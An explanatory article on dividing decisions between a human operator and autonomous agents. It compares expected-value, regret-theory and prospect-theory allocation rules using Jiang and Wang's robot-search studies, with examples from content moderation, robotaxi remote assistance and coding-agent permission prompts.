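# Dividing decisions between a person and an autonomous agent when human choice is biased and human time is costly

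## The problem: one person and many machine decisions

Human-machine task allocation is the division of work between people and automated systems. In one common arrangement, a single person backs up many machines. The machines can make every decision on their own, but they make more mistakes than the person, who has time for only a few decisions. An allocator must choose which decisions the person handles, and in what order. The allocator may be a program or a person, and each decision it assigns is called an item.

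*Respect Your Emotion* (Jiang and Wang, 2019) simulates ten robots searching a map for 100 objects. Each robot visits the 100 cells in its region one at a time and reports whether each cell holds an object. The robots are cheap and have poor cameras. In the milder of two simulated conditions, a robot reports correctly 70% of the time, whether or not an object is there. No robot visits a cell twice, so it can't correct a wrong report later. One human operator at a station can look through any robot's camera. The operator sees much better than the robots but works more slowly and costs more. At each cell, the robot either accepts its own detection or sends a request to the station.

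### Two options and the expected-value rule

If the robot keeps its own answer, the cost is 0 when the answer is right and L, the error cost, when it is wrong. Jiang and Wang use the same L for a missed object and a false alarm. They assume that the operator's answer is always right, so if the operator takes the item, the cost is the service cost x, whatever the cell holds. The probability that the robot's own answer is right is p.

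| Who settles the item | If the answer is right | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | cost 0, with probability p | cost L, with probability 1 − p |
| Person | cost x, with probability 1 | does not happen |

Jiang and Wang write these costs as negative numbers, which doesn't affect the choice. Their earlier paper, *A Human-Computer Interface Design for Quantitative Measure of Regret Theory* (2018), gives a warehouse example with the same two options. A robot can pick an object off a shelf and risk dropping it, or call a worker who never drops anything.

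The simplest way to choose is to compare average costs. The machine's answer costs p × 0 + (1 − p) × L on average, which is (1 − p)L. The person costs x every time. An allocator that minimises average cost therefore sends the item to the person when

x < (1 − p)L.

This is the expected-value rule, and its right-hand side is the most that the person's help can be worth on that item. Jiang and Wang set L at 30. With p = 0.7, the machine's expected loss is 0.3 × 30 = 9, so the person's help is worth up to 9. With p = 0.9, it is worth up to 3. At a service cost of 5, the first item would go to the person and the second would stay with the machine. If x exceeds L, no value of p justifies a referral, because even a certain error would be a smaller loss than x.

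Only the ratio of x to L matters for this rule, but someone has to set it by judging how bad a missed object is compared with using a given amount of the operator's time. Jiang and Wang chose their values for the simulation and did not derive them from wages or losses.

The value of p also depends on what the robot reports. In the simulation, each cell has a probability between 0 and 0.2 of holding an object. For a cell at 0.1, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) gives the following figures, which are not Jiang and Wang's. A report of an empty cell is right about 95% of the time, but a report of an object is right only about 21% of the time, because objects are rare and false alarms outnumber correct detections. The average over both kinds of report is still 0.7, but with L = 30 the person is worth about 1.4 on a report of an empty cell and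 about 24 on a report of an object. An allocator that uses the robot's actual report can therefore place the person's time far better than one that uses only the camera's general accuracy.

### Which items, how many, and in what order

The expected-value rule considers each item on its own. When several items compete for the same person, the allocator must decide whether each item goes to the person, how many the person takes, and in what order. In the search team, the robots and the station share these decisions. Each robot decides whether to send a request for its own cell. A program at the station then collects the requests, rejects some and puts the rest in a queue. It does not order them by arrival, so an urgent new request can go ahead of those already waiting. Ten accepted requests can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways.

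These choices depend on one another because the service cost rises with each place further back in line. In the milder condition of *Risk-aware Decision-making in Human-multi-robot Collaborative Search* (Jiang and Wang, 2022), it is 1.5 for the first place, 3 for the second, and so on. By the expected-value rule, an item with p = 0.7 justifies a service cost of up to 9. It should go to the person if the fifth place is free (7.5) and stay with the machine if only the seventh is left (10.5). At the sixth place the two options tie. Only the number of items ahead of it differs between these cases. Jiang and Wang therefore treat the ordering of a fixed number of robots and the choice of that number as two parts of one problem.

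### What human service costs

The single number x covers several drawbacks of having a person decide. One is pay, since a person's time is more expensive than a robot's. Another is interrupted work. The warehouse worker in Jiang and Wang's example has to stop another job, walk to the robot and pick up the object before going back. A third is delay, during which the machine stands idle or the situation it needs help with gets worse. The last is fatigue, which affects people but not robots.

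Service cost rises with queue position mainly because of delay. Pay and interruption are much the same for the first request in line as for the seventh, but the simulated operator completes only three requests in each time step. The first robot in line therefore gets its answer within one step, while the seventh waits until the third. To reflect this, Jiang and Wang write the service cost at position n as x_n. They use x_n = 1.5n for a fresh operator with an easy task and x_n = 10n for a very tired one. With x_n = 10n, the service cost at third place is 30, equal to the cost of the error that the person is there to prevent.

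Both schedules are crude. They have no fixed part, so pay and interruption seem to grow with the length of the line as well. They represent fatigue as a steeper slope for the whole run, although a real operator starts fresh and tires with the work. Fatigue can appear only as a cost, because the person in the two-option table never makes a mistake. The schedules also leave out how one item affects the others. When the station accepts a request near the front, everything behind it waits longer, and the request's own x_n does not include that added wait. In practice, the cost of service depends on position, how much the person has already done, and how fast new items come in.

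### Other systems with the same structure

Companies divide decisions this way on a much larger scale. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses software to decide on posts that clearly break or clearly follow its rules, and sends the unclear ones to human reviewers. The software orders the reviewers' queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. The potential harm corresponds to L, and delay does more harm when a post is spreading fast. But the likelihood of a violation is not the same as 1 − p, because when a post almost certainly breaks the rules, the machine's answer is probably right and a reviewer adds little.

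Meta has quickly shifted content review from people to AI. In March Meta (2026) said that people would keep a key role in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that by June AI did half of the company's content review and Meta planned to replace 90% of its review staff. In November employees complained to the *Guardian* of "skeleton teams" and wrongful removals, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). Meta replied that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against violating content. If that figure is right, the assumption that the person is infallible fails for the average post, and referring a post to a person makes sense only for the kinds of post on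 which people still do better.

Remote staff fill the operator's role for driverless taxis. Waymo had about 70 of them on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They answer questions from the driving software rather than watching the cars continuously. The software may reject their advice, so unlike the search operator, they do not have the last word. US Senator Markey complained that none of the seven companies that answered his inquiry disclosed how often their remote staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate the task load, m, the number of items that go to a person in a fixed period.

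Software agents that write code and run commands on a user's computer raise the problem on a smaller scale. Such an agent can ask the user for permission before each command. Each time it asks, it refers the decision to the user and interrupts their work, often dozens of times a day.

### Where human bias can enter

People's choices depart from expected value in systematic ways. *Challenges of human–machine collaboration in risky decision-making* (Xiong, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that people judge likelihood by how typical an event seems or how easily an example comes to mind, and that they stay too close to the first number they see. Even when people are shown the probabilities, they often do not choose the option with the highest expected utility. In a system with an allocator, these biases can affect decisions at three separate points, and evidence about one is of little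 use for judging the others.

A designer can build the bias into the allocator by replacing its expected-value rule with a model of how people actually choose. This changes which items reach the person, but not how well the person answers them.

The person who reviews an agent's decisions can also be biased. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers stopped it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers were working in a test environment and might have taken more care with their own projects, and Anthropic published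 the figures in support of replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even so, the testers fell far short of the perfect person in the two-option table. When the person errs too, referral is worth only L times the difference between the machine's error rate and the person's. A reviewer who stops 13.6% of dangerous commands averts about a seventh of the expected damage, but the interruption takes just as much time as if the reviewer had averted all of it.

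The remaining place is the behaviour of a person who runs the queue. In Jiang and Wang's search team, a program runs it, so the operator can look through the robots' cameras without also having to manage the robots. Many workplaces have no such program, and the person who does the work also picks the next item and decides what to leave to the machine. For example, a Claude Code user who tells the agent not to ask again about some class of commands is acting as the allocator, and removes every later command of that class from the queue without looking at it.

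### The origin of regret-based search aids

Yue Wang, an engineer at Clemson University, proposed deliberately building human bias into the allocator. Wang (2015), in *Regret-based Bayesian sequential decision-making for human-agent collaborative search tasks*, considered a team of autonomous agents that search an area with one human operator, and asked when the team should switch from autonomous to manual sensing. Wang first worked out an optimal strategy by Bayesian methods, then altered it to account for regret, the feeling that another option would have turned out better. Wang described the resulting decisions as "suboptimal but more human-like".

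Wang justified accepting worse decisions by citing research on teams. It found that teams whose members share a mental model, a common picture of the task and how to make decisions in it, perform better than teams whose members' models are more accurate but less alike. On this reasoning, an allocator that chose as the operator would might gain more in cooperation than it lost in accuracy. The 2015 paper compared the strategies with and without regret in simulation, and *Regret-Based Automated Decision-Making Aids for Domain Search Tasks* (Wang, 2016) presented the approach in a full journal article.

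Wang's students and colleagues then needed to measure regret. In regret theory, a person making a choice compares each outcome with what the rejected option would have given. Liao's master's thesis under Wang, *Quantitative Measures of Regret and Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed a way to measure regret for search and assembly work. Rahman, Liao and colleagues (2017) applied the method to manufacturing in *Regret-Based Allocation of Autonomy in Shared Visual Detection for Human–Robot Collaborative Assembly*. Jiang's *Modeling Human Decision-Making Under Risk Based on Regret-Theory and Fuzzy Logic* (2017) stated the aim most strongly, arguing that robots act as an extension of their supervisor and so should use the same criterion for asking for help as that person does. By 2019 the model also ordered the queue, and both the ten search robots and the program at their station chose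 by regret theory.

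## How people's choices under risk depart from expected value

Most people depart from expected value in two ways. They pay a small sum to avoid an unlikely large loss, even when the sum exceeds the average loss, as buyers of insurance do. For example, many people pay 6 to avoid a 5% chance of losing 100, although the average loss is 5. They also gamble to avoid a sure loss when the gamble would probably cost only a little more. Given a choice between losing 94 for certain and a 95% chance of losing 100, many people gamble for the 5% chance of losing nothing, although the gamble loses 95 on average.

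In the choice between a machine and a person, the sure cost is the service cost x and the possible loss is the error cost L. Someone who follows both patterns asks for help when x is low, even though the machine is probably right, and relies on the machine when x is high, even though it is probably wrong. Economists call accepting the sure cost risk-averse and taking the gamble risk-seeking. Jiang and Wang argue that neither is an anomaly, since most people show both. A general like or dislike of risk can't explain the combination, because it would favor the same option in both cases.

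### Regret theory

Regret theory explains both patterns by how people expect to feel afterwards. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published one version in 1982, and David Bell published another that year in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*. Bell suggested that money alone does not fully describe an outcome, and that people may accept less money to avoid regret.

In regret theory, the chooser compares the options separately in each state, meaning each way things can turn out. The choice between machine and person has two states. Choosing the person wastes x if the machine would have been right and saves L − x if it would have been wrong. The regret function Q turns each difference into a weight, and the chooser averages these weights over the states.

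Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2007), in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, describe Q as increasing with the difference d and odd, meaning that Q(−d) = −Q(d), so an advantage for one option is an equal disadvantage for the other. For positive differences, Q is also convex, meaning that its slope increases, so one difference of 20 counts for more than two differences of 10. Bleichrodt and colleagues call this convexity regret aversion. If Q is a straight line, regret theory gives the same choices as expected utility theory, in which a person averages the personal values of an option's outcomes.

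Q combines the value of the outcomes with the feelings that the comparison produces. Suppose a person gets an outcome worth u and misses one worth v. The experience is worth u + R(u − v), where R is the added pleasure or pain of the comparison. With the opposite choice, it would have been worth v + R(v − u). Subtracting the two and writing d for u − v gives

Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d).

Q is convex if large regrets hurt disproportionately more than small ones and the pleasure of a large success does not fade as quickly.

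### The functions used for robots

To put this into a robot, Jiang and Wang needed formulas for Q and for w(p), the weight a person gives to a stated probability. They chose

Q(d) = a1·sinh(a2·d) + a3·d

w(p) = exp(−b1(−ln p)^b2)

where the a and b parameters are positive and differ from person to person. The hyperbolic sine, sinh, is almost a straight line near zero and then climbs almost exponentially. Jiang and Wang divide all costs by the size of their range before applying Q, because the range of costs in view affects how people judge any one of them.

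The economist Drazen Prelec proposed the formula for w(p) in 1998. With b1 = 1 and b2 = 0.65, for example, w(0.05) is about 0.13 and w(0.95) is about 0.87, so people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. If a robot is right 70% of the time, its chance of being right gets a weight of about 0.60, which leaves 0.40 for its errors instead of 0.30.

With costs written as positive numbers, the net advantage of the person over the machine is

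(1 − w(p)) × Q(L − x) − w(p) × Q(x).

The first term is what the person saves if the machine would have been wrong, and the second is what the person wastes if it would have been right. When Q(d) = d and w(p) = p, the formula reduces to the expected-value rule, (1 − p)L − x.

The two opening choices show the effect of convexity. This example sets w(p) = p, which removes probability weighting, and uses the illustrative values a1 = 1, a2 = 3 and a3 = 1, not Jiang and Wang's. With costs divided by 100, Q(0.06) is 0.24 and Q(0.94) is 9.30, so the larger difference is about 16 times the smaller one but counts almost 39 times as much. When the person costs 6 and the machine has a 5% chance of error, the net advantage of using the person is 0.05 × 9.30 − 0.95 × 0.24, or about +0.24, and the item goes to the person. When the person costs 94 and the machine has a 95% chance of error, it is 0.95 ×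 0.24 − 0.05 × 9.30, or about −0.24, and the item stays with the machine. The unlikely state decides both choices because it contains the large difference, which comes from a costly machine error in the first case and from spending 94 on unneeded help in the second.

Probability weighting pushes both choices the same way, because it treats the 5% as larger than it is. The two patterns alone are therefore not enough to tell whether someone has a convex Q, distorts probabilities, or does both.

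### Prospect theory

The prospect theory of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) explains the same patterns without appealing to regret. *Predicting Human Operator's Decisions Based on Prospect Theory* (de Souza, Chanel and colleagues, 2020) summarises the theory. People first settle on a reference point and treat better outcomes as gains and worse ones as losses. They value a gain of size d at d^α and a loss of size d at −λd^β. Because λ is greater than 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which is called loss aversion. Exponents below 1 make each further unit of gain or loss matter less. People then weight these values by w(p), a function of the probability p, instead of by p itself.

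If the reference point is paying nothing, every outcome of choosing between machine and person is either a loss or zero. The factor λ multiplies both options, so it has no effect on the choice. With exponents of 0.88 and the probability weights above, prospect theory still predicts both patterns. The person pays 6 because a 5% chance of loss counts as 13%, and gambles rather than pay 94 because a 95% chance of loss counts as only 87%.

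The reference point can differ from zero. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that people's expectations set it, so a salary of $50,000 feels like a loss to an employee who expected $60,000. An operator who expects to handle an item might likewise regard x as already spent. A right answer from the machine would then be a gain of x, and a wrong one a loss of L − x. Regret theory uses the same two differences, but its Q steepens as they grow, while prospect theory's value function flattens. With this reference point, loss aversion would also matter and would favour calling the person.

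Prospect theory predicts that rewording the same options may change people's choices, because wording can move the reference point. Regret theory has no reference point and gives no reason to expect this.

Regret theory predicts effects that standard prospect theory rules out, because prospect theory values each option by itself. Under regret theory, an option's appeal depends on the alternative and on which outcomes of the two options occur together. It should also depend on whether the person will learn what the rejected option would have given.

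### Cyclic preferences

Regret theory allows cyclic preferences because it compares options in pairs. In the table below, each state has a probability of one third and the figures are costs.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 10 |

Every option costs 0, 10 or 20 with equal chances, so expected value, expected utility and prospect theory all rate the options as equally good. But a person with a convex Q prefers B to A. A costs 10 less than B in two states and B costs 20 less than A in the third, and a convex Q gives one difference of 20 more weight than two differences of 10. The person prefers C to B and A to C for the same reason.

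Bleichrodt and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, as regret theory predicts. They also cite Starmer and Sugden's 1993 warning that people give an event more weight when an experimenter lists it as two smaller events, which could explain much of the apparent support for regret theory.

A well-known objection to cyclic preferences is the money pump. Someone who holds A but prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C would pay a little for each trade and end up with A again and less money. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), responded by extending regret theory to choices among more than two options. Under the extended theory, a person with cyclic preferences over pairs does not keep trading in a cycle forever, and no trader can bankrupt them this way.

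Ruling out cycles would leave little of regret theory. *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (2023) proves that, in its model, regret preferences are transitive, meaning free of cycles, only for one particular form of the regret function. Bikhchandani and Segal had argued in 2011 that a regret-based preference that is complete, transitive, monotonic and continuous is expected utility. *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"* (Chang and Liu, 2024) gives counterexamples to a related proposition in that paper, which held that a transitive and continuous regret-based preference must treat options with the same distribution of outcomes, such as A, B and C, as equally good. They are not counterexamples to the main theorem, which assumes more.

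None of this affects a single item if the person never makes a mistake. Every queue position then has a sure cost, so only the machine is risky, and the cheaper of two positions is better in every state. Jiang and Wang prove that the person's net advantage over the machine falls steadily as the service cost x rises. A higher x reduces what the person saves if the machine is wrong and increases what the person wastes if it is right, and Q preserves the direction of both changes. So if the person beats the machine at a cost of 8, the person also beats it at 5. A cycle is therefore impossible, because it would require the machine to beat a cheaper position and lose to a more expensive one.

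The proof holds only if the person's cost is certain. A person who can make mistakes is also a risky option, and two risky options and one sure one are enough for a cycle. The same problem can arise if the allocator chooses among two detection programs and a perfect person.

### Measuring one person's model

Bleichrodt and colleagues made the first quantitative measurement of Q, using 82 students in Rotterdam. For each student, they first found a series of sums of money whose steps had equal value to that student. The median student's series ran from €200 to €1,220. They then found the probabilities at which the student liked two lotteries equally, and used these to calculate how much a difference of several steps counted compared with a difference of one. They excluded 26 students, 16 of them for extreme risk aversion. Of the remaining 56, 30 had a mostly convex Q, 12 a mostly concave one,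 and 14 a mixture.

Q was not convex for small differences. If Q is set to 1 for a difference of one step, its median values for two, three, four and five steps were 1.53, 2.25, 3.18 and 4.33, compared with 2, 3, 4 and 5 for a straight line. The second step added only about half as much as the first, and each later step added more than the one before. Jiang and Wang's formula is convex from zero upwards, so it can't reproduce the smaller increase at the second step. One of the study's three consistency checks also failed, because two measurements that should have agreed under regret theory gave median probabilities of 0.60 and 0.74. However, the students were choosing between gains, and Q might look different for costs.

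In their 2018 study, Jiang and Wang measured Q for costs, with a choice between a warehouse robot and a human worker. They looked for the value of p at which a subject liked the two equally. At that point, p*, the net advantage is zero, which means that

Q(L − x) = Q(x) × w(p*) / (1 − w(p*)).

Each p* therefore links two points on Q. The study expressed costs as fractions of an amount that each student said they would significantly regret losing. In the first problem, L was 0.9 and x was 0.5, which linked Q(0.5) to Q(0.4). In the next, L was 1 and x was 0.4, which linked Q(0.4) to Q(0.6). Eight such links traced Q from 0.1 to 0.9.

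In the first problem, someone who follows expected value likes the options equally at p = 0.44, which makes Q(0.4) four fifths of Q(0.5), as it would be if Q were a straight line. A student who liked them equally at p = 0.40 would make it only two thirds, which suggests that Q is convex if the student took probabilities at face value. The links alone can't show whether the student did, so Jiang and Wang calculated a Q for each candidate w(p) and kept the pair that best fitted the student's answers. Errors can also build up along the chain. If each link came out 10% too high, the last point would be more than twice its true value. Bleichrodt and colleagues simulated such errors for their own chain, which was half as long, and found no major problem.

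The program varied p over up to ten questions to find each p*. It approached the point of equal preference from both sides and averaged the results, because people's answers tend to stay too close to the starting point. L stayed between 0.9 and 1 so that a change in the range of costs would not alter the choices. Students rated how well statements such as "I prefer Robot to Human" matched their feelings. The screen also showed the expected value of each option, because people in pilot tests had tried to calculate these values in their heads. Showing them may have drawn some answers towards the expected-value rule.

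Jiang and Wang recruited 14 graduate students in mechanical engineering, paid each a flat $10, and dropped two as outliers. The remaining 12 each answered 80 problems used to fit the model and ten others used to test it. They answered the test problems twice, halfway through the session and at the end. On average, the model correctly predicted 76.67% of these test choices, while the students gave the same answer both times on only 71.67% of the problems. On the problems they answered consistently, the model correctly predicted 91.85% of their choices.

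The model's score is better than it first looks, because a model that gives one answer per problem could not have scored above about 86%. When a student gives two different answers to a problem, such a model can match only one of them. But the averages are based on small numbers. One student repeated only three of ten answers, so the model's perfect score on that student's consistent answers covers just three problems.

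The study does not report how well expected value or prospect theory fits the same answers. It therefore shows that a regret model can fit these students' answers, but not that it fits them better than another model would. The students received flat pay, so careless answers did not reduce their earnings. None of them worked with a robot, and Jiang and Wang wrote that the benefit to human-robot teams was "still a hypothesis". They later used one student's parameters, those of subject 12, in a simulated search team.

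### An experiment on how drones word their requests

De Souza and colleagues tested prospect theory on a task closer to an operator's job. Twenty unpaid graduate students each supervised three simulated drones. Some students had eight first-aid kits to deliver to earthquake victims, and the others had eight containers for collecting rocks on Mars. Both groups saw the same screen, and only the story differed. When a drone found something, it requested permission to act, and the student had 10 seconds to answer before the request was treated as refused. Some requests mentioned, for instance, a 60% chance that the kit would be useful, and others mentioned a 40% chance that it would be wasted. Each student completed ten missions of about three minutes.

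Over 1,982 decisions, the positive wording raised the odds of a yes by roughly 29%. Prospect theory can explain this effect, but regret theory cannot, because the two wordings describe the same probabilities and outcomes. However, some students said that at first they had looked only at the percentage and had not noticed that the sentences differed. A student who misreads a 40% chance of waste as a 40% chance of success will refuse more often.

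Students also said yes more readily as they used up kits or containers. De Souza and colleagues explain this by a change in reference point: students at first felt that they owned the supplies and saw using one as a loss, but later saw it as a gain. The time limit could also explain it, because a kit left unused at the end of a mission is worth nothing. The evidence that the story affected choices was weaker. Students said yes more often when the story involved earthquake victims than when it involved rocks, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level, and the comparison was between two small groups of different people.

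A model fitted to three quarters of the decisions correctly predicted about 82% of the rest in each story. Students said yes to about 65% of the earthquake requests, so the model did much better there than always guessing yes would. But when the stated probability was between 40% and 60%, where the right choice is least obvious, the model predicted yes for nearly every earthquake request, so its 76% accuracy in that range is just the share of requests to which students said yes. De Souza and colleagues hope a system could use such predictions to pick the wording most likely to get the answer its guidelines call for.

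### Which theory predicts choices best

The students in this experiment never learned whether a kit had helped anyone. *The coexistence of loss aversion and regret aversion in decision making* (2026) suggests that this lack of feedback matters. Participants chose between pairs of lotteries, and some learned the outcome of the lottery they had picked, some learned both outcomes, and some learned neither. Without feedback, their choices strongly supported prospect theory. With feedback, their choices reflected both prospect theory and regret theory, though loss aversion had more influence than regret. *Regret theory and risk attitudes* (Somasundaram and Diecidue, 2017) also found that feedback affects attitudes to risk and regret. Most of its participants were averse to regret, but they did not show the attitudes to risk that regret theory predicts.

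When the operator in the search team checks a cell, they learn at once whether the robot was right and the referral unnecessary, but nobody may ever find out when a robot keeps a wrong answer. If people mainly regret the mistakes they discover, an operator could come to regret wasted referrals more than missed errors. Jiang and Wang's Q doesn't account for this effect, since it gives a difference of a certain size the same weight whether or not anyone will learn of it.

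Larger comparisons test how well each theory predicts choices across many problems. In 2022, He, Analytis and Bhatia compared 58 published models, and a later form of prospect theory that uses Prelec's functions predicted best. Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, repeated the comparison on 1,565 choice problems from 15 of the original 19 data sets, leaving out those with data errors or repeated problems. They added BEAST, a model the earlier study had left out because it needs simulation.

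BEAST simulates a person who considers the expected values and also imagines a few possible outcomes. It has no curved value function and no probability weighting. Some imagined outcomes follow the stated odds, and others follow distorted odds, such as every outcome being equally likely or the worst always happening. The person imagines outcomes for both options together and compares them, so anticipated regret affects the choice. But an outcome that does not come to mind adds no anticipated regret, however much regret it would cause. For example, a machine error with a probability of 5% has a 77% chance of not appearing in five draws at the stated odds. In regret theory, by contrast, the possible error affects every choice.

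Prospect theory with Prelec's functions remained the best model for people whose other choices had been used in fitting. A more flexible version of BEAST came fifth on data sets that mixed gains and losses and tenth on those with gains only, but it beat all 58 models on the two data sets that consisted entirely of randomly selected problems. On mixed gains and losses, both versions of BEAST also predicted new people's choices about as well as prospect theory did. Agassi and Plonsky conclude that accurate prediction does not require a curved value function or probability weighting. They did not report separate results for choices between losses, such as an allocator's choice between x and L.

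The average across people can also hide differences between them. Peterson, Mancoridis and Griffiths (2023), in *To each their own theory*, fitted more than 20 theories separately to each of 300 people, who had each made 300 decisions with feedback. Most of the theories fit at least some people best, and the most successful one was best for almost 60 of the 300. Regret theory, prospect theory and a model that switches between versions of prospect theory did particularly well. Simple rules of thumb, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is better, did badly.

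Each person had faced a different set of problems, which might have favoured different theories. To check this, Peterson and colleagues looked at the 1,000 pairs of people with the most problems in common. The same theory fitted both members best in 11.5% of these pairs, against 11.1% expected by chance, so sharing problems made almost no difference. The check is weak, since no pair shared more than 25 of their 60 problems. Peterson and colleagues accept that noise may explain part of the ranking, but doubt that it explains most of the ranking because the leading theories are so unlike one another. If they are right, an allocator meant to match its operator's choices has to identify which theory fits that operator, as well as estimate the parameters. Jiang and Wang, by contrast, fitted regret theory to all 12 of their students.

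## When human service is worth its cost

An allocator that follows regret theory sends an item to the person when the person's net advantage over the machine is positive. Write q(d) for the value of Q at a cost difference d, after scaling d by the range of costs. The person takes the item when

(1 − w(p)) × q(L − x) > w(p) × q(x),

which rearranges to

w(p) < q(L − x) / (q(x) + q(L − x)).

The left-hand side depends only on the machine's reliability, and the right-hand side only on the two costs. If Q is linear and w(p) = p, the person takes the item when p is below 1 − x/L, which is the expected-value rule again.

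### An example with a squared regret function

Jiang and Wang's function for Q makes the arithmetic awkward, so the figures below use the simpler q(d) = (d/L)² for positive differences, with w(p) = p and L = 30. These figures are not Jiang and Wang's results.

At a service cost of 10, sending an item to the person saves 20 if the machine would have been wrong and wastes 10 if it would have been right. Squaring makes the saving count four times as much as the waste, so the item goes to the person unless the probability p that the machine is right exceeds 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1). Under the expected-value rule, the limit is 0.67 (2 to 1). At a service cost of 20, the saving is 10 and the waste is 20, so the limit falls to 0.20, compared with 0.33 under the expected-value rule. At 15, the saving and the waste are equal, and both rules give 0.50.

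The same pattern holds for any Q that is convex from zero upwards, because such a Q gives the larger difference more than its proportional weight. When x is below half of L, the larger difference is what the person might save, so the regret rule sends the person more items than the expected-value rule does. When x is above half of L, the larger difference is what the person might waste, so the regret rule sends fewer. When x is exactly half of L, the differences are equal and the shape of Q doesn't matter.

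The rule also gives the highest cost at which help on a given item is still worthwhile. With the squared Q, this is L / (1 + √(p/(1 − p))).

| p | Highest price, expected value | Highest price, squared regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 11.9 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 18.1 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 22.5 |

*Risk Premiums for Decision Regret* suggests that people who fear making the wrong decision may pay a premium to avoid regret. In the table, that premium is 4.5 at p = 0.9 and is not noticeably larger at any other p. At p = 0.1, the allocator errs by the same amount in the other direction, turning down help that costs 23 and would save 27 on average.

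Under Jiang and Wang's lower cost schedule, 1.5 per place, the service cost reaches 15, half of L, only at the tenth place, so the regret rule always favours the person in a shorter queue. An item with p = 0.7, which tied at the sixth place under expected value, would now go to the person even at the seventh. Under their higher schedule, 10 per place, the service cost already exceeds half of L at the second place.

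### Why each item has a single price limit

These limits make sense only because the net advantage falls as the service cost rises. Jiang and Wang prove this by differentiating the net advantage with respect to x. With costs written as positive numbers, the derivative is

−(1 − w(p)) × q′(L − x) − w(p) × q′(x).

Q always increases, so both slopes are positive. Both weights are also positive unless the machine is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. The derivative is therefore negative.

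When x = 0, the net advantage is (1 − w(p)) × q(L), which is positive, so free help is always worth having. When x = L, it is −w(p) × q(L), which is negative. The net advantage falls continuously as x rises, so it crosses zero exactly once, and each item has exactly one price limit. An allocator that rejects a request at the third place does not need to check the fourth.

The proof does not require Q to be convex. By a similar argument, the price limit falls as the machine becomes more reliable, because a higher p puts less weight on the possible saving and more on the possible waste.

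### How large the effect is for measured regret functions

Squaring probably exaggerates the effect. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, measured regret functions for 50 students in Rotterdam and fitted a power function to them. An exponent of 1 gives a straight line and 2 gives a square. The exponent was 1.67 for the pooled data and averaged 1.37 when fitted to each student separately. These students valued money almost linearly, so the exponents can be used for the curvature of Q. With these exponents, the referral rule gives the following values for the highest p still sent to the person when L = 30.

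| Exponent of Q | x = 10 | x = 15 | x = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected value) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1.37 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 1.67 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With an exponent of 1.37, the highest price worth paying at p = 0.9 is about 5.0, so the premium over expected value is 2 instead of 4.5.

An average also obscures the fact that the rule is reversed for some people. Of the 50 students, 35 had a convex function and 15 had a concave one. An allocator built on a concave function sends fewer items to the person when the cost of help is low and more when it is high.

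Even the median person may not fit the rule at small costs. In the median values that Bleichrodt and colleagues published in 2007, Q for a difference of four steps was only 3.18 times Q for one step. If an error costs five steps and the person costs one, these values put the highest p at which the decision goes to the person at 0.76, below the expected-value figure of 0.80. These figures come from choices between gains, but they show that the halfway result requires Q to be convex from zero upward.

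The measurement method can itself add convexity. Jiang and Wang convert each probability of equal preference to odds. If the true probability is 0.70, the odds are 2.33. An answer 0.05 too low gives 1.86 and one 0.05 too high gives 3, so errors that cancel out in the probabilities still raise the average odds. Averaging several answers, as Jiang and Wang do, reduces this bias but does not remove it. Bleichrodt and colleagues tried a similar procedure in extensive pilot sessions and dropped it. The procedure was least stable near 0 and 1, where a small error changed the odds a great deal.

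### How probability weighting moves the crossing point

The halfway result also assumes that people give a 50% chance a weight of 0.5. At x = 15 the threshold on w(p) is 0.5 for every Q, but the p with that weight can differ from 0.5. With the Prelec weights used earlier (b1 = 1 and b2 = 0.65), it is about 0.57, so items with p between 0.50 and 0.57 go to the person, although the expected-value rule would leave them with the machine.

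With the squared Q and these weights, the two rules cross at a service cost of about 16 instead of 15. With a linear Q, the weighting alone would move the crossing to about 19, because this w(p) equals p only at p = 0.37. The convex Q offsets most of that increase. For someone who gives a 50% chance more than half the weight, the crossing would be below 15.

Away from the crossing, weighting increases both departures from expected value. It raises the highest p sent to the person from 0.80 to 0.91 at a service cost of 10, and lowers it from 0.20 to 0.12 at a service cost of 20.

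### When the person can be wrong

Suppose the person is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the machine, and each such mistake costs L on top of the service cost. Under expected value, the highest p at which a decision goes to the person falls by the same 5 percentage points. At x = 10, it falls from 0.67 for an infallible person to 0.62.

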